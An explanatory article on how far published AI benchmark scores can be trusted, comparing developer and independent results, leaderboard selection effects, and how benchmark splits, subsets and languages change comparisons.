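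A paper that introduces a model often copies competing models' scores from another source. Anyone taking Claude's score from OpenAI's table should therefore check where OpenAI got it. A developer that reruns its rivals' models avoids copied scores, but it still chooses the settings and has more reason to find the best prompt for its own model than for theirs.

### Epoch AI's check of eight developers

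Epoch AI tested whether developers' scores on GPQA Diamond agree with its own. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had run on the benchmark and compared its average score with the developer's.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
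| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI used a z-test, which divides the difference by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. The threshold for significance is again 1.96, in either direction. The largest of the eight z-scores was 1.0, so none of the differences was significant.

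The test can only detect large differences. A developer's score would have to be off by 3.9 to 6.3 points to fail (the last column of the table, which is 1.96 times the standard error). If all eight scores had been overstated by exactly 3 points, all would have passed. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores from developers, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. That may be a small upward bias or chance. If each developer were equally likely to land above or below Epoch AI, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

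The standard error in the table includes uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark. Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions, so a comparison of their scores can leave that uncertainty out. With 16 passes, Epoch AI's usual number, random variation in GPT-5's answers would add at most about 0.6 points of error to the average. The developer's score also has random error, which depends on how many passes it averaged. If developers published their number of passes, readers could detect much smaller disagreements between the scores.

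Epoch AI had found a much larger disagreement earlier. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The same z-test gives 3.3, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish the prompt and temperature. This case isn't among the eight in the later comparison, which used Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic.

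### A wider comparison of matched pairs

Sam Donahue's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship program SPAR, covered more benchmarks and found a larger average gap. Donahue found 194 usable pairs of scores, on 15 benchmarks, in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. US and Chinese developers did not differ significantly.

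The pairs came from three databases, which often use different names for the same model or benchmark. A language model matched the names and, according to SPAR's *How We Built This*, repeated uncertain matches three times to see whether the answers agreed. Pairs also had to pass a check that both tests used the same method. If the databases didn't record the method, the language model judged whether it was the same. Reuel and colleagues found that these details are usually missing, so some of the 5-point gap probably comes from unrecorded differences in tools or effort.

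The developers' scores in the study came mostly from LLM Stats, a third-party leaderboard that copies them from papers and announcements, so copying errors could also affect the result. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning models when he chose between variants. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the 194 pairs share only 15 benchmarks and a difference in settings on one benchmark can affect every pair that uses it.

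The example on SPAR's website is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The website calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but the average is 5 points. The gap is similar to those Epoch AI found on the same benchmark. If most GPQA Diamond gaps are this small, other benchmarks must account for most of the 5-point average.

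### How often different sources disagree

Readers can rarely check one party's score against another's. In Evaluation Cards, a database of about 102,000 results that Reuel and colleagues built, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark have scores from only one party. Of the roughly 900 other pairs, 7.2% have scores that differ by more than 5%, the threshold that Reuel and colleagues use.

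The database has 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differ by more than the threshold. This is much higher than the percentage for all 900 pairs, probably because most of those pairs have no two scores on the same metric and so can't exceed the threshold. For someone choosing between two scores that look comparable, 51.9% is the more relevant figure.

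Evaluation Cards and Epoch AI cover different tests, which may explain why Epoch AI found no significant difference for any of its eight models. Epoch AI's test, GPQA Diamond, is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, and the prompt made little difference to a recent model's score on it. Evaluation Cards also includes agent tests, on which the harness can change a score by 10 points or more. Epoch AI's gaps are all smaller than 3 points, so they would also fall below the 5% threshold.

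Some of the 94 disagreements may be noise. On a 198-question test, two single runs of a model that scores 80% can differ by more than 5 points up to about a fifth of the time by chance alone, and the threshold doesn't account for this. A disagreement can also be between two outside organizations, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a developer inflated its score.

On the evidence so far, a developer's GPQA Diamond score is probably within about 3 points of what an independent tester would get. There is no similar assurance for agent benchmarks, where developer-only reporting is also most common (15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks).

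### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored over 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where other models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or let the model compute for longer, and it had mentioned "aggressive" use of computing time when it announced the score. OpenAI's result also probably came from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from a newer release, which still predated the benchmark's corrected version. The public o3 was also a different model, according to ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the public version for speed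 and everyday use.

Both scores could therefore be accurate. OpenAI's showed what an unreleased version could do with a lot of computing time, and Epoch AI's showed roughly what customers could expect in April 2025. A table of available models should use Epoch AI's 10%. A history of when AI first reached 25% on FrontierMath could use OpenAI's figure, with a note that the public couldn't use that version.

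Epoch AI had a financial tie to OpenAI, which had funded the development of FrontierMath, secretly according to The Decoder. Epoch AI still published a score far below the one OpenAI reported, but a record of who ran a test should also include who paid for it.

### Scores that changed within hours

A score copied correctly from the original source can be wrong by the next day. OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it and republished it with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies with the version online the following evening.

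| Score | 2:23 p.m. | After 5 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was 9.8 points in the first version of the post, 19.6 in the second and 14.6 the next evening. Someone copying the post accurately could have recorded any of these leads, depending on when they read it.

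The changes didn't all favor OpenAI. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of how available models perform. Outsiders can't judge which figure for the hallucination rate was better. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's system card omits the number of items in that test.

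A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the live post later listed 99.99%, according to Forlini. OpenAI may have replaced the result at maximum effort with the best result at any effort setting. With the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, though the latter doesn't exactly match the 99.99% in the post.

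Anyone who copies from a launch post should record the date and, if possible, save an archived copy. A scientific paper with numbered versions is easier to cite reliably. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score.

### When the official leaderboard is out of date

Official leaderboards avoid some of these problems. The people who run them know the benchmark best, and some test every model with the same harness on questions that developers have never seen. But some official leaderboards accept results from developers, and Epoch AI relies on the benchmark's creators to check these submissions. Creators may also stop updating a leaderboard when they move on to other work, which can cause problems, as it did with Video-MMMU.

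Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that as of 2025 no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4% on Video-MMMU. It gives the best score as 66%, for a small model called Keye-VL-1.5-8B. Both figures come from the official leaderboard.

Developers had published much higher scores by then. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 84.6% with reasoning, about 10 points above the human baseline. Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November, according to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. Even OpenAI's older o3 is listed at 83.3%.

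The official leaderboard was out of date. The AI Index chart has 25 models, and the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. Different test settings probably don't explain much of the gap, since GPT-4o scores 61.2% both on the official leaderboard and in the list that includes GPT-5. GPT-4o's score in that list may have been copied from the leaderboard, in which case the match would not show that the settings were similar. Even so, the settings would have to add more than 10 points to GPT-5's score for its true level to be below the human baseline.

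For Video-MMMU, the copied leaderboard, LLM Stats, was more useful than the official one. It ranks 22 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first. Their average score of 77.9% is above the human baseline that, according to the AI Index, no model had reached.

The AI Index says it takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures, and assumes companies report their results accurately. Under that policy, it could have used the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores. The leaderboard supported only the claim that no model *listed on it* had reached the human baseline. Claiming that no model anywhere has reached a given level also requires checking developers' recent announcements, because a single score missing from the leaderboard can make the claim false.

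### Selection on a leaderboard

Even a current leaderboard can favor some developers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. Arena then converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let a few developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and withhold the disappointing ratings. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's vote data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They also found that training on this data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena-style prompts.

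Private testing can raise a rating through luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. According to the AI Index, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were only 22 points apart in March 2026, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the votes. An error of 20 points could easily change their order.

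Arena disputed the paper's conclusions, replying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that it publishes a rating only for the model a developer releases, so no developer can report its best test result. This answers part of the criticism well, because new votes after the release gradually correct a rating that was high by luck. But the developer can still release the version that voters liked best, and a company that can test 27 versions has more to choose from than one that tests a single version. The resulting rating may fairly measure what Arena's voters prefer and still overstate how good the model is at other work.

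Meta's case also shows why a leaderboard entry should give the exact model name. Critics said Meta used specialized versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings. Meta denied reports that it had boosted its scores by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### What independent testers add

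Independent testers are the best source for comparing models from different companies, because they can run every model in the same way. Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and no system prompt in its own tests. It also publishes a log of every answer and how it was scored for most of its benchmarks, so anyone can use these to carry out the paired test described earlier.

Developers' scores can be too high, but independent testers can also underrate a model, because the same settings don't necessarily suit every model equally. According to its FAQ, Epoch AI tests OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, although OpenAI has reported slightly better coding scores with its newer interface.

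The larger problem is that independent testers don't cover every model and benchmark. Epoch AI can't test models that a company uses only internally, and it leaves some expensive benchmarks to their creators. *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, Dartmouth's guide to choosing a model in its chat service, says independent groups can't keep up with new releases. Anyone compiling a comparison from independent scores alone may have to leave out the newest models, which are often the ones readers want to know about.

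*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test models before launch. Developers would give auditors access to the model at least a week early, and the auditors would commit to publishing the results on release day. They could run each benchmark twice, once with a standard harness and once with the developer's own tools. The paper compares this to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997 and was initially attacked by carmakers. Showing both scores in OpenAI's table would have prevented much of the confusion about Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Auditors would still have to verify that the model they tested early is the one customers get.

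### An order of preference

The best source depends on the question:

| Question | Where to look first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these models is better under the same conditions? | One tester that ran all of them | The harness may suit some models better |
| How high can this model score? | The developer's latest report | The developer chose the settings |
| What can a customer expect? | An independent run of the released model | The test may use an older release or a bad host |
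| Has any model reached a certain level? | Recent scores from every source | One unusual run can decide the answer |
| What does the benchmark contain? | The benchmark's own paper | A later version may have changed it |

The most common task is to fill one column of a table with scores for several models. For that purpose, a reasonable order is:

1. Scores from one independent tester, or from an official leaderboard whose creators ran the tests themselves, if it covers all the models.
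2. The same tester's scores for as many models as possible, with each remaining cell taken from that model's own developer and clearly marked.
3. Each developer's score for its own model, if no tester covers enough of them.
4. A score from a rival's table or a third-party leaderboard, only if the original can't be found.

This order favors taking all of a benchmark's scores from one source over choosing the best source for each model's score. If a tester's harness lowers every score by 3 points, the differences between models are still correct. But if one model's score comes from that tester and another's comes from its developer, the 3 points look like a difference between the models. Harnesses rarely affect all models equally, but using the same one removes at least part of the error.

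A third-party leaderboard is still a good place to start looking for scores. For example, LLM Stats lists a Video-MMMU score for Gemini 3 Pro, and someone compiling a comparison can then look for its source. The number they use should come from the page of whoever ran the test.

When two good sources disagree, the compiler should show both if there is room. Averaging Anthropic's 65% and Epoch AI's 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give 60%, a score that neither obtained. Always taking the higher score favors models that more people have tested. If two equally reliable scores each have a standard error of 2.8 points, the higher one will be about 1.6 points too high on average, while a model's only published score has no such upward bias.

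In Evaluation Cards, 98.2% of the pairs have scores from only one party, so for most cells the compiler must either use what that party reported or leave the cell empty. A developer's score on a simple test like GPQA Diamond is usually safe to use if it is labeled. On an agent benchmark, a score from an unknown harness could be off by more than the gap between the models in the table, so an empty cell may be better.

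## Which part of the benchmark was used: splits, subsets and languages

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, with the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a split that excludes tasks human checkers considered unfair. A table column labeled "SWE-bench" could contain either score. If it listed one model's score on the full benchmark next to another's score on Verified, two equally good models could appear 17 points apart.

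Scores on one split of a benchmark can't be converted into scores on another at a fixed rate. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested several models on the full *SWE-bench* and on Lite, a split of 300 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored about twice as high on Lite as on the full benchmark (2.67% against 1.31%), but Claude 3 Opus scored only slightly higher (4.33% against 3.79%). These Lite scores amount to 8 and 13 solved tasks, so part of the difference may be luck. Still, doubling Claude's full score to estimate its Lite score would have given 7.58%, which is far too high.

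### How creators divide a benchmark

Some benchmarks are split by topic. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, for example, has separate sets of tasks for airlines, retail and telecoms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 62.6%, 81.1% and 96.7% on these sets, and the older o3 at 64.8%, 80.2% and 58.2%. GPT-5 is 2.2 points behind o3 on airlines and 38.5 points ahead on telecoms. Of GPT-5's three scores, the post's introduction includes only the one for telecoms.

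Splits can also differ in the input the model receives. On the long videos in Video-MME, OpenAI reported 72.0% for GPT-4.1 without subtitles and 78.7% with them.

Other splits are based on difficulty. The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each fix would take a programmer, so users can separate the 196 tasks estimated at under 15 minutes from the 45 estimated at over an hour. Benchmark creators can also have people check the questions and keep only the sound ones, or run existing models and keep the questions they get wrong. Which of these last two methods the creators choose greatly affects how fair a hard split is.

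### GPQA

GPQA has three nested sets: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and Diamond with 198. Two experts in each question's field and several skilled people from other fields tried to answer it. The main set leaves out questions that these attempts suggested were faulty or too easy. Diamond keeps only those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which also raises the experts' score on that set. Because the selection was based on people's answers, Diamond doesn't target any particular model's weaknesses.

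Writers often leave out the split's name. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes GPQA as a set of 448 questions, which is the main set, but most developers report scores on Diamond. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 nano's score as 50.3% on "GPQA" in the text but lists that score under GPQA Diamond in its table. Someone who relied on that text and the 448-question description would attribute the score to the main set instead of Diamond.

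### SWE-bench

| Set | Tasks | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,294 | Past fixes in 12 Python projects that made at least one failing test pass |
| Lite | 300 | Short, self-contained fixes from the full set |
| Verified | 500 | Tasks from the full set in which three developers found no serious flaw |
| Pro, public | 731 | Larger fixes from 11 open projects |
| Pro, held-out | 858 | Similar fixes from 12 other projects, kept private |
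| Pro, commercial | 276 | Similar fixes from the private code of 18 startups |

Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept the 11,407 accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded changes that didn't install properly or didn't make any failing test pass. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, 850 (37%) come from the web framework Django, so a model that is good at Django has a considerable advantage.

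The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-bench Lite partly because such a hard benchmark could discourage newcomers, and partly to save money. According to the SWE-bench page on Lite, they made it easier by removing tasks that had images, links or descriptions under 40 words, and tasks whose fixes changed more than one file.

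For Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests could reject correct solutions (61.1%) or the description was too vague (38.3%). About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI chose 500 of these, taking as many of the longest ones as possible and picking the rest at random.

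Verified also has fewer long tasks than the full set, which might by itself explain GPT-4o's higher score. OpenAI tested this by comparing scores within groups of tasks with similar time estimates. Within these groups, scores on Lite were about the same as on the full benchmark, as expected if Lite simply has more easy tasks. Scores on Verified were higher, so removing impossible tasks must explain part of the increase.

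Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected new tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro* instead of selecting old ones. Every fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for the full SWE-bench. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are therefore different benchmarks, despite their similar names. The SWE-bench website also lists a Multilingual set, which covers nine programming languages.

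Models can rank differently on Pro's public and commercial splits. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8%, but on the commercial tasks Claude solved 9.1% and GPT-5 solved 15.7%. The 0.9-point public difference is well within chance. The 6.6-point commercial difference is larger than the roughly 5.5 points needed for statistical significance when comparing separate runs of this size. Claude may have seen more of the public code in training, or the startups' code may suit GPT-5 better. Only these two models appear in both tables, so there is little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

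### When a score leaves out some items

Some testers use a subset that has no name, such as the 477 Verified tasks that OpenAI could run reliably. OpenAI's posts for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 list the same 23 omitted tasks, and *Introducing GPT‑5* describes the 477 as "a fixed subset", so these scores are comparable with each other, though not strictly with scores on all 500.

The possible error is easy to calculate. If a model scores s on the 477 tasks and would score m on the missing 23, its score on all 500 is

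(477s + 23m) / 500 = 0.954s + 0.046m.

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it solved them, so leaving them out raised its score by at most 3.4 points. OpenAI published the lower bound for GPT-4.1, whose score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures.

The likely error is much smaller. If GPT-5 could solve half of the missing tasks, its full score would be 73.8%. Epoch AI leaves out 16 Verified tasks for similar reasons. It calculated that removing them from a public leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in that leaderboard's runs, so most of them can be solved.

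Even so, the 23 tasks OpenAI left out aren't a random sample. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib, which supplies 8% of the full SWE-bench, and only two come from Django. Leaving them out could also change the ranking of models with close scores. A model with 74.5% on all 500 tasks would seem to be 0.4 points behind GPT-5, but GPT-5 would have to solve at least 16 of the missing 23 to stay ahead.

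The same calculation applies to Humanity's Last Exam, where it matters much more. About 14% of its 2,500 questions include an image. Some models only read text, so their developers report scores on the text-only questions. The score on the full exam is about 0.86t + 0.14v, where t is the score on text-only questions and v is the score on questions with images.

A model that scores 50% on the text-only questions could score anywhere from 43% to 57% on the full exam. In OpenAI's launch table, 7.8 points separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so comparing a text-only score with a full score could create or hide a gap almost that large. A text-only model's score should be labeled as text-only, without counting the image questions as wrong, unless readers want to know how the model would do on the whole exam.

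### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects. By 2024 the leading models all scored about 86% to 87%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

MMLU-Pro's developers first ran eight small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added science and mathematics problems from other collections. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, so that most questions had ten options in total. Human experts checked the answers, with help from another model that flagged supposedly wrong options that might be correct. Because MMLU-Pro contains only part of MMLU, in modified form, it should have its own column.

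GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was 1 point on MMLU and 9 points on MMLU-Pro. Having less room for lucky guesses explains very little of this. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, moving from four options to ten would only widen a 1-point gap to 1.2 points. The subject scores suggest a better explanation:

| MMLU-Pro subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
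| All 14 subjects | 72.6 | 63.7 | 68.5 |
| Engineering | 55.0 | 35.9 | 48.4 |
| Physics | 74.7 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| Math | 76.1 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| History | 70.1 | 67.7 | 61.4 |
| Psychology | 79.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Law | 51.0 | 51.2 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o leads GPT-4 Turbo by 13 to 19 points in the three subjects that require calculation and by less than 3 points in the other three. MMLU-Pro's larger gap therefore mostly reflects better quantitative reasoning, and a law firm would learn little from it. Whether GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus scores higher also depends on the subject.

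GPT-4 Turbo may also have scored low because it found the wrong options it had written convincing. Wang and colleagues report that writing the options gave it no extra advantage, but the greater concern here is a disadvantage. GPT-4 Turbo wrote options for law and psychology too, and the near-ties in those subjects suggest that any such effect was small.

### Should a comparison use the hardest split?

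A common rule is to use the hardest split available, and MMLU-Pro is the best argument for it. Strong models answer nearly all the easy questions correctly, so these questions make the benchmark more expensive to run without separating the models. A 9-point gap on 12,032 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

But most hard splits are much smaller than the benchmark they come from. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a lead on GPQA Diamond has to be about 1.5 times as large as a lead on the main set to be equally convincing. A hard split distinguishes models better only if it widens the gaps between their scores by more than it widens the margins of error.

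Hard splits are also of little use for comparing weak models. If one model scores 0% and another 1%, we can't tell from those scores which is better at ordinary work. For this reason, SWE-bench Lite was more useful than the full SWE-bench for evaluating some early systems.

Faulty questions are another problem because every model fails them, which makes them look like hard ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, so a subset of just those 138 tasks would have more than triple the proportion with known flaws. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, based on an OpenAI audit of its 731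 public tasks.

Finally, a split can be unfair to a model whose failures were used to select the questions. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 questions, including 10 that both fail, so each scores 80%. If the creator keeps only the 20 questions that A failed, and both models give the same answers again, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

### DeonticBench's hard sets

DeonticBench (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), released in April, has all of these problems to some degree. Its 6,232 tasks require applying written rules, such as calculating someone's federal tax or an airline's baggage fee. Models either answer directly or write a program in the logic language Prolog that calculates the answer.

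To find hard tasks, Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on every task, asking for Prolog programs. A task counted as potentially hard if at least one of the six programs failed. This criterion is loose, since a task that each model had a 95% chance of solving on each run would still have a 26% chance of qualifying. People then removed ambiguous cases. Dou and colleagues kept some of the remaining tasks for the hard sets and returned the others to the training data.

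| Domain | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best score on hard tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 100 | 35 | 44.4 (o3) | 28.6–60.0 |
| Claims about tax law | 276 | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 53.0–85.6 |
| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 90.8 (o3) | 83.8–96.3 |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 36.0–57.9 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 55.1–88.1 |

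The scores for tax calculations and baggage fees are accuracies. The others are macro-F1 scores, which give both possible answers equal weight. Each score in the table is the best of 24 results, from eight models each tested with three kinds of prompt, so it is probably somewhat too high.

The intervals are so wide that many large differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 27.6% on tax calculations when they had to write Prolog without examples. Judged by the published intervals alone, this 16-point lead isn't statistically significant. The housing set shrank from 5,314 tasks to 78, so a lead on the hard set would have to be about eight times as large to be equally convincing.

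When the models answered the yes-or-no housing questions directly, they scored between 17 and 32, although flipping a coin would usually earn 40 to 50. The models must have systematically chosen the opposite of the official answer. They may share a misreading of the law, or some official answers may be wrong. Selecting questions that models fail would favor both kinds of question, which would explain the low scores.

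Using GPT-5.2 to help select the tasks may also have put it at a disadvantage. It scored below the older GPT-5.1, which wasn't used for the selection, in 12 of 15 combinations of domain and prompt. Dou and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't necessarily help on these tasks, but the selection may partly explain GPT-5.2's lower scores. GPT-5.1 led in 9 of the 10 comparisons that required Prolog, the format used for the selection, and in only 3 of the 5 with direct answers. There are too few comparisons for a firm conclusion.

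o3 also helped to select the hard tasks, yet it has the best score in two domains. But o3 had written the reference programs for the benchmark as well, and Dou and colleagues discarded tasks for which two attempts at a program failed. The benchmark had therefore already lost tasks that were too difficult for o3.

The hardest-split rule works well for comparing strong models if the split has at least several hundred items, people have checked the answers, and none of the models in the table was used to choose the items. GPQA Diamond meets the last two conditions but is rather small. DeonticBench's hard sets are more useful for studying why models fail than for ranking them. If a table includes much weaker models, the full benchmark is usually better.

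### Translated and local tests

Benchmarks can also be split by language, and a multilingual score is an average over the languages the tester chose. Multilingual benchmarks are usually translated from English ones. OpenAI's MMMLU contains MMLU's questions, professionally translated into 14 languages, including Spanish and Yoruba. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, including English, and MMLU-ProX extends MMLU-Pro to 29.

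Translation keeps the questions the same, so a drop in the score mostly reflects the language. But it also keeps the original's cultural focus. A Hindi version of MMLU still includes questions about American law and history. Global-MMLU (2024) reports that annotators labeled 28% of a sample of MMLU's questions as requiring culture-specific knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Model rankings changed depending on whether the test included all questions or only the culturally specific ones.

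Tests from local sources, such as MILU, which uses exam questions from India, avoid this problem. They are better for deciding whether a model will be useful in a particular country, but scores in different languages are hard to compare because the exams may differ in difficulty. A model might score lower in Tamil than in Hindi only because the Tamil exam was harder.

The choice between English and multilingual scores can reverse a ranking even when the questions are the same. These are the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-4.1 in 2025:

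| Model | MMLU | Multilingual MMLU | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 91.8 | 87.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.8 | 85.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5 | 78.5 | 9.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.9 | 80.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 81.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80.1 | 66.9 | 13.2 |

In English, GPT-4.1 mini beats o3-mini, which beats GPT-4o. In the multilingual test, the order is reversed. Scores drop the most for the models sold as "mini" or "nano", probably because they have less capacity for rarer languages. Someone choosing a cheap model for customers in several countries could easily pick the wrong one by relying on the English scores.

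Including English changes the average less when it covers many languages. Adding English to an average of 14 others would raise GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.6 points. With only three others and the same 9-point drop from English, it would add 2.3 points. The choice of the other languages can matter more. If a model scores 88% in twelve languages and 68% in Swahili and Yoruba, its average is 85.1% with those two and 88% without them. A multilingual score should therefore come with a list of the languages, preferably with the score for each.

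### Indian and global models in August 2026

Comparison is harder when developers choose different benchmarks, because their models may have no scores to compare. Agarwal and Jain (2026), who both work for an Indian government agency, collected published scores for Indian models, four leading global models and three smaller global ones in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. They ran no tests of their own.

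| Benchmark | Best leading global model | Best smaller global model | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | – | – | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | – | – | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | – | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 77.1 | 49.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2 | 54.3 | – |

All the Indian scores in this table are from Sarvam AI's Sarvam-105B. Its highest scores are on MMLU and MATH-500, older tests that the developers of the global models no longer report. If the empty MMLU cells were filled from OpenAI's 2025 table, Sarvam-105B would rank between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 and look close to the frontier. But it is 10 points behind the best global model on MMLU-Pro and more than 50 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam.

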